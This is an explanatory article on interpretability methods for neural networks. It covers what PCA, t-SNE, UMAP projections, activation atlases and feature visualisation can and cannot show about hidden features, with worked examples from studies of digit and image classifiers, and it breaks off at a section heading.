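# What projections of hidden activations reveal about a neural network, and where they fall short of explaining its features

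## Hidden activations, projections and what counts as explaining a feature

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a simple non-linear function to it, and outputs one number, its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights automatically, so no programmer decides what a hidden unit will respond to, and people have to examine the network after training to find out.

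Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, and one of its oldest methods is to plot hidden activations. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations of one hidden layer, reduces each set of activations to two or three coordinates and plots the results. The plot may show clusters, a line or a ring, and such a shape is sometimes a sign of what the network represents. How far this inference holds depends on how the plot was made and on facts about the network that no plot contains.

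### From a layer to a cloud of points

A hidden layer with 70 units outputs 70 numbers for each input. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, form the input's activation vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with 70 axes, one per unit. The more similar two inputs' activations are, the closer together their points lie.

A direction in the space is a fixed combination of units, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The dot product, written v·x, measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest.

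People can't visualize 70 dimensions, and layers in large language models have thousands. A projection is any map from activation vectors to a few coordinates that can be plotted. Some projections, such as t-SNE and UMAP, bend the cloud of activation vectors to keep near neighbours close together. Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common linear method, shows the cloud from a particular angle without bending it.

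### Principal component analysis

PCA predates both neural networks and the computers that made it practical. For a layer with d units and a set of n inputs, it works as follows.

1. Centre the data. Subtract from each unit's activations their average over all inputs, so that the middle of the cloud sits at the origin. Call the centred vectors x₁, …, xₙ.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The entry in row j and column k is the average product of units j and k. The diagonal holds each unit's variance, and an off-diagonal entry is far from zero when two units tend to vary together.
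3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v of length 1 that satisfy Cv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue.
4. Sort the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. These are the principal components, and they are all perpendicular to one another.
5. Plot each input at the coordinates (v₁·x, v₂·x).
6. Report the share of variance that the plot retains, (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

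The variance of the cloud along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. Maximising this variance gives Cv = λv, so v is an eigenvector of C and the variance along it is the eigenvalue λ. The first component is therefore the direction in which the cloud spreads most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the earlier ones. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) point out that a plot of the first two components is also the flat two-dimensional picture closest to the original points, as measured by the sum of squared distances. In their example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each, the first two components carry 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a flat plot loses less than 5%. Many analysts keep enough components to reach about 70% of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call common but subjective.

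Some properties of PCA affect how to read a plot of activations. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so different software can produce mirrored plots of the same data. Variance depends on scale, so a unit whose activations are ten times larger than another's has a hundred times the variance, whatever its role in the network. Projection can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them, so two points far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. Two points that overlap in the plot may still differ greatly along a direction it leaves out.

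PCA's larger assumption is that directions with large variance are the interesting ones. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect, and illustrates two cases in which PCA fails. In the first, the data track a person on a Ferris wheel. The wheel's angle alone describes every position, but PCA returns two straight axes instead. In the second, the data spread along two axes that are not perpendicular, and PCA misses both because it can only return perpendicular axes.

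### Two features that PCA mixes

The case of oblique axes is easy to work through by hand. Suppose a layer has two units and the network encodes two properties of the input in it, with strengths s₁ and s₂. The strengths are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first property moves the activation vector along (1, 0) and the second moves it along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The activation vector is then

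x = s₁(1, 0) + s₂(0.6, 0.8) = (s₁ + 0.6s₂, 0.8s₂).

The first unit has variance 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, the second has variance 0.64, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 2λ + 0.64 = 0, which gives 1.6 and 0.4. The matching eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5.

The first component lies along the sum of the two original directions, (1.6, 0.8), which is a multiple of (2, 1). The second lies along their difference, (0.4, −0.8), which is a multiple of (1, −2). Each input is therefore plotted at about 0.89(s₁ + s₂) on the horizontal axis and 0.45(s₁ − s₂) on the vertical. The two components carry 80% and 20% of the variance, so the plot preserves every distance exactly, but neither axis corresponds to one of the two properties. If s₁ tracked whether a text is in French and s₂ whether it is about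 food, the first component would peak on French texts about food. A researcher might well label it "French cuisine", which would fit the extreme examples but misdescribe the network.

More data would not help, because PCA uses only the covariance matrix, and many different pairs of directions produce the same one. Two perpendicular properties with variances 1.6 and 0.4, lying along (2, 1) and (1, −2), would give the matrix above. If all the strengths followed a bell curve, the two situations would produce identical clouds. If each property were absent from most inputs, the cloud would form two crossing bands along the true directions. A person could see the bands in the plot even though the PCA axes ran between them, and methods that use more than covariance could recover the directions. Shlens points to one such method, independent component analysis. PCA recovers the original directions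 only when they are perpendicular and the properties' variances differ. If the directions are perpendicular but the variances are equal, the eigenvalues are equal too, and PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes.

### Neurons, directions and features

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, whether or not the network uses it. The features in the example were given in advance, but nobody has a list of the features in a real network, and researchers do not agree on a stricter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and warned against settling on any of them too early. Their working assumption, shared by much later research, is that features correspond to directions, with each active feature adding its own direction to the activation vector in proportion to its strength,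 as s₁ and s₂ do above.

There is some reason to expect those directions to coincide with single neurons. Most hidden layers apply their non-linear function to each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Where no such function applies, as in the vectors that a language model assigns to words, it makes no sense to ask what one axis means, because one could rotate the whole space, reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights and get a model that behaves identically.

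Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites vision neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of an earlier language model, GPT-2, but that only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. A neuron that GPT-4 could not explain well does not necessarily have several meanings, since it may track one concept that GPT-4 lacks. Still, explaining neurons one at a time worked poorly here, with fewer than 2% of the explanations passing that threshold.

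The two-unit layer shows part of the reason. Its features do not line up with the axes, so its first unit outputs s₁ + 0.6s₂ and responds to both. The computation may also require mixtures. A network can approximate the product of two inputs x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and some of its neurons will then respond to the sum and others to the difference. If someone varies x and y one at a time, these neurons will appear to respond to two things. However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there are only two features and the network has room for both.

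Superposition is a different and more troublesome cause. A layer in superposition encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear weakly active too. If each feature is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together, and the non-linear function can remove the weak activations.

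Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, the input had 20 features, each equal to zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compressed them into five hidden dimensions and was trained to reconstruct all 20, with a heavier penalty for errors on the more important ones. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs with exactly opposite directions and later in more complex arrangements. Without the final non-linear step, it did not store these extra features. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training. It is harder to establish how much of the polysemanticity in large models superposition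 explains, and Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending their results to real networks.

PCA gives a layer with five dimensions only five components, however many features the layer encodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a key reason why researchers who want to break a network into its parts have largely moved to other methods. Researchers still widely use PCA for visualization.

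### What a plot leaves open

Researchers were examining hidden layers in this way by the late 1980s. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) grouped the hidden patterns of a small network by similarity. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) did the same for a network that had learned to predict the next word in simple sentences, and obtained a tree that divided nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) applied PCA to the 70 hidden units of a network that predicted words in sentences with relative clauses, and found that the second component separated singular from plural subjects. Most of the difficulties that later work faced were already present in these studies.

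The first question is whether the structure in a plot is present in the full space. A ring in two dimensions may be the projection of a more complicated shape, just as a helix seen end-on looks like a circle. A plot can also miss structure that is present. Elman found that the network marked how deeply a clause was embedded in its sentence, but the pattern appeared in a plot of components 1 and 11, and a plot of the top two would not have shown it. Clusters that are separate in a PCA plot are also separate in the full space, but clusters that are separate in a non-linear map may not be.

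A shape that is present in the full space may still only reflect structure already in the data. Photographs of the same object resemble each other before any network has processed them. Elman's tree of nouns and verbs has a subtler version of this problem, which Tony Plate pointed out and Elman printed in a footnote. Elman had averaged the hidden patterns over every context in which a word occurred to get one vector per word. Hidden patterns in this kind of network depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of the same type follow the same kinds of words, so their averages will be similar even if the network has learned nothing. Elman suggested clustering the individual occurrences instead. Another check is to draw the same plot for the raw inputs, or for a copy of the network with random weights, and see whether the shape also appears there.

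Variance along a direction does not show whether the network uses the structure found there. The next layer receives the activation vector only through its weights, so activations can vary widely along a direction perpendicular to all of those weights without changing anything downstream. A direction with little variance can still matter a great deal if the weights on it are large. In Elman's second network, the difference between singular and plural subjects lasted through an intervening clause and disappeared once the main verb had arrived, just when the task stopped requiring it, which is consistent with the network using that difference. But the network's activations also distinguished successive relative clauses in sentences where the prediction task did not require it. Elman also warned that PCA is linear while later layers may combine the components non-linearly, so PCA could give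 an incomplete picture of the computation.

The more direct test is to intervene by changing the activations during a run and observing how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model completing "the capital of France is". A researcher replaces some of its activations with those recorded on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the replaced activations carry something that the output depends on. The swap gives no information about what the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

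The last question is what each direction means. People usually name a direction by collecting the inputs that score highest on it and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues describe this method as unreliable. It often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions, and in a study of the language model BERT, people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A feature-level explanation has to include what a neuron, direction or group of directions stands for, when it is active, and what later layers do with it. A plot with coloured points offers evidence on the first two at best, and only for the inputs in the plot.

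Researchers have more direct routes to each part of such an explanation. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen property from activation vectors. Feature visualisation uses optimisation to create an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron or direction. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them, so it can yield more candidate features than the layer has dimensions. The most demanding route is to reconstruct the whole algorithm from the weights and check that it predicts the network's behaviour. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues went further with the units that detect curves in an image classifier, building the parts by hand and replacing the originals with them.

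## Digit classifiers drawn as maps of neighbouring points

The network in Elman's 1991 study had 70 hidden units, but by the mid-2010s image classifiers had layers of a thousand units or more. Researchers often published two-dimensional maps of these layers as a sign that training had worked. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) examined what else network designers could learn from such maps.

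The experiments used two kinds of network, each trained separately on three standard collections of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, SVHN contains colour photographs of digits from house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and deer. One network was a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers of 1,000 units, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The other was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and then passes the results to ordinary layers, the last with 512 units. On SVHN, the perceptron classified 77.38% of test images correctly and the convolutional network 93.76%.

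For each map, Rauber and colleagues used t-SNE to project one layer's activation vectors for 2,000 images, then coloured each point by its image's true class. To measure how well the classes separated, they calculated the share of each point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belonged to the same class as the point. They averaged this share over all points to get the neighbourhood hit, which would be about 10% if ten equally common classes were scattered at random.

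### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the algorithm, whose full name is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. PCA yields a formula that gives coordinates for any activation vector. t-SNE has no such formula. It starts with points on a plane and moves them until their neighbours there resemble their neighbours in the full space.

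1. Convert distances into neighbour probabilities. For input i with activation vector xᵢ, every other input j gets the probability p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²), where k runs over all inputs except i. Near inputs get most of the probability.
2. Set the width σᵢ for each input. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, often between 5 and 50, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have. Formally it is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities p(j|i), in bits. The algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives this value, so σᵢ is small where points are dense and large where they are sparse.
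3. Make the probabilities symmetric: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n for n inputs.
4. Calculate similarities on the map. If input i sits at yᵢ on the plane, then qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), scaled so that all the q values sum to 1.
5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is zero only when the two sets of similarities match.

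The formula in step 4 falls slowly with distance, so it is said to have a heavy tail. At distance 3 it gives 0.1 before scaling, whereas the bell curve exp(−d²) gives about 0.0001. Moderately similar inputs can therefore sit far apart on the map without much penalty, which reduces the crowding in the middle of the map that affected an earlier version of the method. The divergence in step 5 rises a lot when close neighbours are drawn far apart, but only a little when distant inputs are drawn close together. In effect, neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other until the forces balance. They can balance in many ways, so two runs from different random starts can end in different maps.

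UMAP, published in 2018, belongs to the same family. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and arranges the resulting graph on the plane. It differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger attraction, which produces tighter and more distinct clusters, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025). Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo used UMAP alongside PCA on the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025). They preferred it to t-SNE because, they said, it keeps large-scale relationships better. In tests by de Bodt and colleagues on four datasets, t-SNE preserved nearest neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce every distance, did best on large-scale structure.

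### Before and after training

| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 67% |
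| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% |

Rauber and colleagues expected a network with random weights to separate the MNIST digits much less well than the raw pixels do, but it did almost as well. Handwritten 0s already resemble each other as images, and random layers preserve much of that resemblance. Most of the separation between the ten clusters was therefore there before training, which the trained map alone cannot show. With SVHN, the untrained network barely grouped the house numbers by digit, so the grouping is mostly a result of training, and it is stronger in the last layer than in the first.

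The maps also helped to find errors. Misclassified images tended to lie where the colours mixed. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the SVHN training images on one map, and one of those two had the wrong label. But neighbourhood hit measures how well a map separates the classes, not how faithfully it reproduces the layer. A map could separate points that are neighbours in the layer and still score highly, as long as each resulting group had a single colour.

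Rauber and colleagues also drew maps in which each point is a neuron. They calculated the correlation r between the activations of every pair of neurons across the images and defined the distance between them as 1 − |r|, so two neurons are at distance 0 if their activations are perfectly correlated, whether positively or negatively. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the neurons on a plane. In the convolutional network trained on MNIST, the neurons that best distinguished 8s from other digits were scattered before training and close together afterwards. The neurons of the SVHN network formed rough groups, one for each digit.

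The MNIST map shows that training produced many neurons that track the same class. Rauber and colleagues took this to show that training creates sets of neurons that work together, but the map does not establish that. Two neurons that each track whether the image is an 8 must correlate with each other, so they will be neighbours on the map even if the output layer does not use one of them.

### Light digits and dark digits

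The main discovery came from SVHN, where each digit formed two clusters instead of one on the maps of the trained networks, most clearly for the convolutional network. When Rauber and colleagues looked at the corresponding images, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They knew of no earlier report of this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

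The researchers reasoned that the difference between light and dark digits was irrelevant to naming the digit and that removing it should help. They blurred each image slightly, converted it to greyscale and applied the Sobel operator, which makes edges bright and everything else dark, so that a light digit and a dark one look much the same. Training on these images raised accuracy by 3.96 percentage points for the perceptron and 0.65 for the convolutional network, and the paired clusters disappeared from the maps. Utrecht University's project page for *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* describes the network's separation of bright digits from dark ones more strongly, as "clearly an useless thing to learn".

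That conclusion depends first on whether the two clusters exist in the activations. Rauber and colleagues acknowledged that these methods can produce misleading patterns but considered this one extremely unlikely to be an artefact. Researchers have since learned much more about which aspects of such maps are reliable.

### False clusters and false gaps

The size of a cluster on the map means little. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) demonstrates this with two clusters of equal numbers of points, one tightly packed and the other spread out. They look about the same size in the paper's UMAP plot because UMAP rescales distances around each point. The widths σᵢ have a similar effect in t-SNE.

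The gaps between clusters are less reliable than they look. In t-SNE, this follows from step 1. If the squared distance between every pair of inputs grows by the same amount C, the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator are multiplied by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same. For example, if squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 4 between two clusters, points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so points in different clusters are now only about 1.5% farther apart than points in the same one, but t-SNE draws the same map.

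Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any dataset with clusters has counterparts with arbitrarily weak separation and exactly the same t-SNE maps. They built such a counterpart for real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original. A wide gap on the map is therefore no evidence of a wide gap in the activations. The counterpart's clusters are still real, though faint, because the order of each point's neighbours is the same in both datasets. This insensitivity can also help, since random noise in many dimensions adds a similar amount to every squared distance and so has little effect on the map.

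A gap between two clusters on the map also does not show that the space between them is empty in the original data. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, sampled 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and t-SNE drew two separate clusters. They then moved an extra point in a straight line from one cloud's centre to the other's. Near the midpoint, a step of 1% of the way made its position on the map jump from one cluster to the other. With an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, images whose predicted class was ambiguous also landed inside tidy clusters. Some photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classifier's ten classes, landed among the deer, trucks and cars.

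Some clusters in a t-SNE map do not exist in the data. At low perplexity, t-SNE breaks smooth data into small fragments at arbitrary places. False clusters are the greatest risk when all the inputs are nearly equidistant, as high-dimensional data often are. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at exactly equal distances, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and obtained completely different maps. They proved that changes this small can produce any map t-SNE can draw.

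Running the algorithm several times reveals only some of these errors. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, and on one of them the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) also reports UMAP artefacts that differ between runs with identical settings. But when Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP on points drawn from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, the same false dense and sparse patches appeared in almost every map. They recommend altering the data slightly before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns without much harm to the map's quality.

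These maps can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot draw a single point very far from all the rest, however extreme it is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. A single added point can also disrupt a t-SNE map. When one was placed at the average of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, it became the nearest neighbour of most of them and destroyed both clusters on the map. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could distort its clusters.

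Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found that for large numbers of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the quantity t-SNE minimises is lowest when the map puts nearly all of them in almost the same place. In practice the algorithm usually settles on another arrangement. When they ran it on a sphere with a band around the middle removed, it mostly separated the two halves correctly but put points next to each other that had not been neighbours.

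### The case for the maps

People still use t-SNE and UMAP despite these problems, and the methods' defenders have a good argument. The sharpest dispute has been in biology, where researchers use them to map cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, showed that paths of cell development inferred from such maps could point in the wrong direction or include steps that did not exist. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the critics had judged the maps by the wrong measure. The maps do not preserve distances, but they preserve enough about neighbours and classes to be informative.

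PCA can do badly on this kind of data. Li and Mossel give the example of ten equally spaced clusters in ten dimensions. t-SNE separates the clusters, but a plot of two principal components does not, because the variance is spread evenly over nine directions and the plot shows only two. PCA has a similar problem with real text. When de Bodt and colleagues mapped language-model vectors of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, the first two principal components carried less than 7% of the variance and the PCA plot was blurry. t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics, such as mathematics and video games.

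de Bodt and colleagues compare these maps to microscopes: they can reveal something nobody thought to look for, which researchers should then test by other means. Their own maps had exposed groups of retracted papers and duplicated samples. They advise looking at the data with several methods, varying settings such as the perplexity, and colouring the points by other known properties. They warn against measuring anything on the flat map, including the distances between clusters, and against using it to support a definite scientific claim. Clustering and classification should normally use the higher-dimensional data.

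Other checks identify the unreliable parts of a map. Liu and colleagues score each point by how far it moves when its input changes moderately, which flags many of the misplaced texture images. They also suggest raising the perplexity until a measure of fragmentation stops falling quickly. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes software for finding groups of neighbours that a map has split up.

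### Whether the network learned to tell light from dark

Rauber and colleagues partly met these standards. When their map showed an unexpected pattern, they looked at the images and ran a further experiment. They were also probably right that the pattern was not an artefact. t-SNE received no information about which digits were light, and arbitrary breaks would not have separated light digits from dark ones in class after class. The activations must differ between the two kinds of image, although the width of the gap does not show by how much.

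The difference between light and dark digits is already in the pixels, so a map that separates them doesn't show that the network learned the difference. Suppose a 32 × 32 image shows a black 3 on white, with each pixel running from 0 to 1. In its negative, a white 3 on black, all 1,024 pixels change by 1, so the squared distance between the two images is 1,024. A black 8 on white might differ from the black 3 in 5% of the pixels, which gives a squared distance of about 51. Measured this way, the black 3 is much closer to the black 8 than to the white 3. Photographs of house numbers have weaker contrast and messier backgrounds, and Rauber and colleagues point out that telling light digits from dark ones in them is not trivial. Still, a network could show this split because its layers had never removed it.

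The obvious check is to look for the split between light and dark digits in the raw images and in an untrained network. Rauber and colleagues made both comparisons for the digit classes in MNIST, but for SVHN they showed no map of the raw pixels and coloured the untrained network's map only by digit. That map's neighbourhood hit of 20.94% measures how well the digit classes are grouped, so it can't show whether light and dark digits are separated. A map with all the light digits on the left and all the dark ones on the right, but with the ten digits thoroughly mixed on each side, would score about 10%, the same as random scatter.

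Recolouring the existing map would have done much to settle the question. A better test would measure how often light digits have light neighbours, and dark digits dark ones, in the full activation space, first for the pixels and then for each layer before and after training. If the share were high in the pixels and fell from layer to layer, training would have partly removed the difference between light and dark digits. If the share were low at first and higher after training, the network would have learned to represent that difference.

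The experiment with edge images does not distinguish between these possibilities. The Sobel operator removed the difference from the input, so the paired clusters would have vanished in either case. The 3.96-point gain in accuracy suggests that the perceptron had struggled with some of the variation in the original images, but the preprocessing also removed colour and gradual changes in brightness. Any of these changes could account for part of the gain. The networks trained on edge images were also new, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence of what the original networks did with light and dark.

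Distinguishing 3s on light backgrounds from 3s on dark ones could be useful to a network that had learned to do so. Rauber and colleagues found that one neuron in the convolutional network, number 460, was active mainly for 3s on light backgrounds. It also responded strongly to a 5 on a light background that looked rather like a 3. The output layer adds up weighted activations, so it could give the same answer for both kinds of 3 by combining a neuron that responds only to 3s on light backgrounds with another that responds only to 3s on dark ones.

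To test whether the network's answers depend on a neuron specific to dark 3s, a researcher could set neuron 460 to zero and count the new errors on dark 3s and light 3s separately. If the network began to miss dark 3s but not light ones, its answers would depend on that neuron. If nothing changed, the neuron might be redundant, or its activity might have little effect on the output. Rauber and colleagues did not run this test, and their maps are compatible with either result.

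## An image classifier's activation atlas and pictures of single features

Rauber and colleagues mapped each input as a coloured dot, so they had to look up the original images to find out what a cluster had in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, filled the map with pictures instead. An activation atlas divides a map of one hidden layer into small squares, each showing a synthetic image that produces roughly the activations found there.

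Carter and colleagues made atlases of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that won an image-classification contest in 2014. Its training set, ImageNet, contains photographs from 1,000 classes, such as "grey whale" and "fireboat". A convolutional network applies the same units to every patch of an image, so each layer produces one activation vector per patch. Carter and colleagues built each atlas as follows.

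1. Run one million training images through the network and record the activation vector of one randomly chosen patch from each. In a layer with 512 units, this gives a million points in 512 dimensions.
2. Lay the points out on a plane with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the full activation vectors of all the points in each cell.
4. Use feature visualisation to make an image for each average.
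5. Estimate which classes each cell supports. If h is an activation vector and S_c is the network's score for class c, the estimate is h·∇S_c, where the gradient ∇S_c lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activation. The average over the cell gives its label.

The estimate in step 5 treats all the later layers as linear, so it is fairly direct for the last hidden layer and rougher for earlier ones.

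The pictures let viewers recognise groups that have no class label. In the atlas of a middle layer, one corner contained eyes, fur and noses from many kinds of mammal. Legs and paws appeared below it, followed by bare ground, then beaches and open water. Another region showed people, although ImageNet has very few classes for people. Colouring the dots by class would have hidden most of this, because photographs from different classes, such as starfish, sea lions and hippopotamuses, all contain patches of water.

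The class estimates added information about later layers that a map of positions lacks. In a middle layer, the regions that supported "fireboat" looked like windows, cranes and water. The window region supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so the cranes and water distinguished a fireboat from a streetcar.

The atlas also has the weaknesses of the UMAP map it is built on. UMAP can put points side by side that are far apart in the full space, and step 3 then averages them. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and an image made for that average may not resemble an image made for either point. Carter and colleagues warned that the result depends on UMAP's settings and on the grid size, which can hide important features. They also traced paths across the atlas, such as one from a single fruit to many, but said they did not know how such paths run in the original space.

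### A baseball on a whale

Carter and colleagues also used their method to predict mistakes. In one case, they compared the activations that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark". They placed each activation horizontally by how much more it supported one class than the other, and used t-SNE only to arrange similar activations vertically. On the shark side, one image looked like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. In the last hidden layer, the matching activations supported several classes of ball, most strongly "baseball".

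This suggested that a baseball could make the network misclassify a whale as a shark. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark". As they enlarged the ball, it became "baseball". They also predicted that adding noodles would change the top class from "frying pan" to "wok". That patch worked less well, as expected from the plot, where the noodle images sat closer to the middle.

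They then tried ten patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. For comparison, they also ran patches of random noise, to check that the ten patches did more than cover up the original object. They report that not every pair of classes yielded such a patch, and that they tested only one network.

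This was a stronger test than any that Rauber and colleagues made, because the prediction could easily have failed. However, the prediction came more from the class estimates than from the projection, which had only grouped similar pictures. The experiment also does not show how the baseball raised the shark score. The explanation was that stitching and teeth activate the same direction, but the ball could have acted through other units. A researcher could check by removing that direction from the activations and pasting the ball in again. If the network still classified the picture as a great white shark, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

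### How feature visualisation makes an image

The pictures in the atlas come from a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described in detail. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

I ← I + η∇a(I),

where I is the image, a(I) is the quantity to maximise, η is the step size and ∇a(I) lists how a changes with each pixel. This procedure is called gradient ascent.

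The objective, a(I), can be one unit's activation at one position or over the whole image. Researchers often call a unit applied across the whole image a channel or feature map. The objective can also be the score for a class, or the dot product h·v for any direction v. For the atlas, Carter and colleagues multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, because the dot product alone can be large even when h points in a different direction from v. If v is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while (2.5, 0) has a dot product of 2.5 and a cosine of 1. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.8 for the first vector and 2.5 for the second, so the second scores higher.

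Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise, with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues sorted these constraints, called regularisers, into three families.

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also suppress real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues rotated by up to 5 degrees and rescaled by up to 5%.
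- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second model, trained on real photographs, can generate. The results look the most realistic, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, scaled so that fine detail did not dominate, and separated the colour channels in a similar way. This made the pictures much clearer by changing how the search moves while keeping what it maximises the same. Their images took 2,560 steps.

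The argument for synthetic images is that they can separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the dogs' faces, so they may not show which of the two a unit responds to. If it responds only to eyes, an image optimised to activate it could show eyes without a face.

A single image can still mislead. From its picture, one unit seemed to detect the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images for it at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them, and some of these had no eyes. The unit responded mainly to fur-like texture, including a spoon with a similar colour and pattern. The same technique produced cats, foxes and cars for another unit, an example of polysemanticity.

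### Whether the images help people predict a unit

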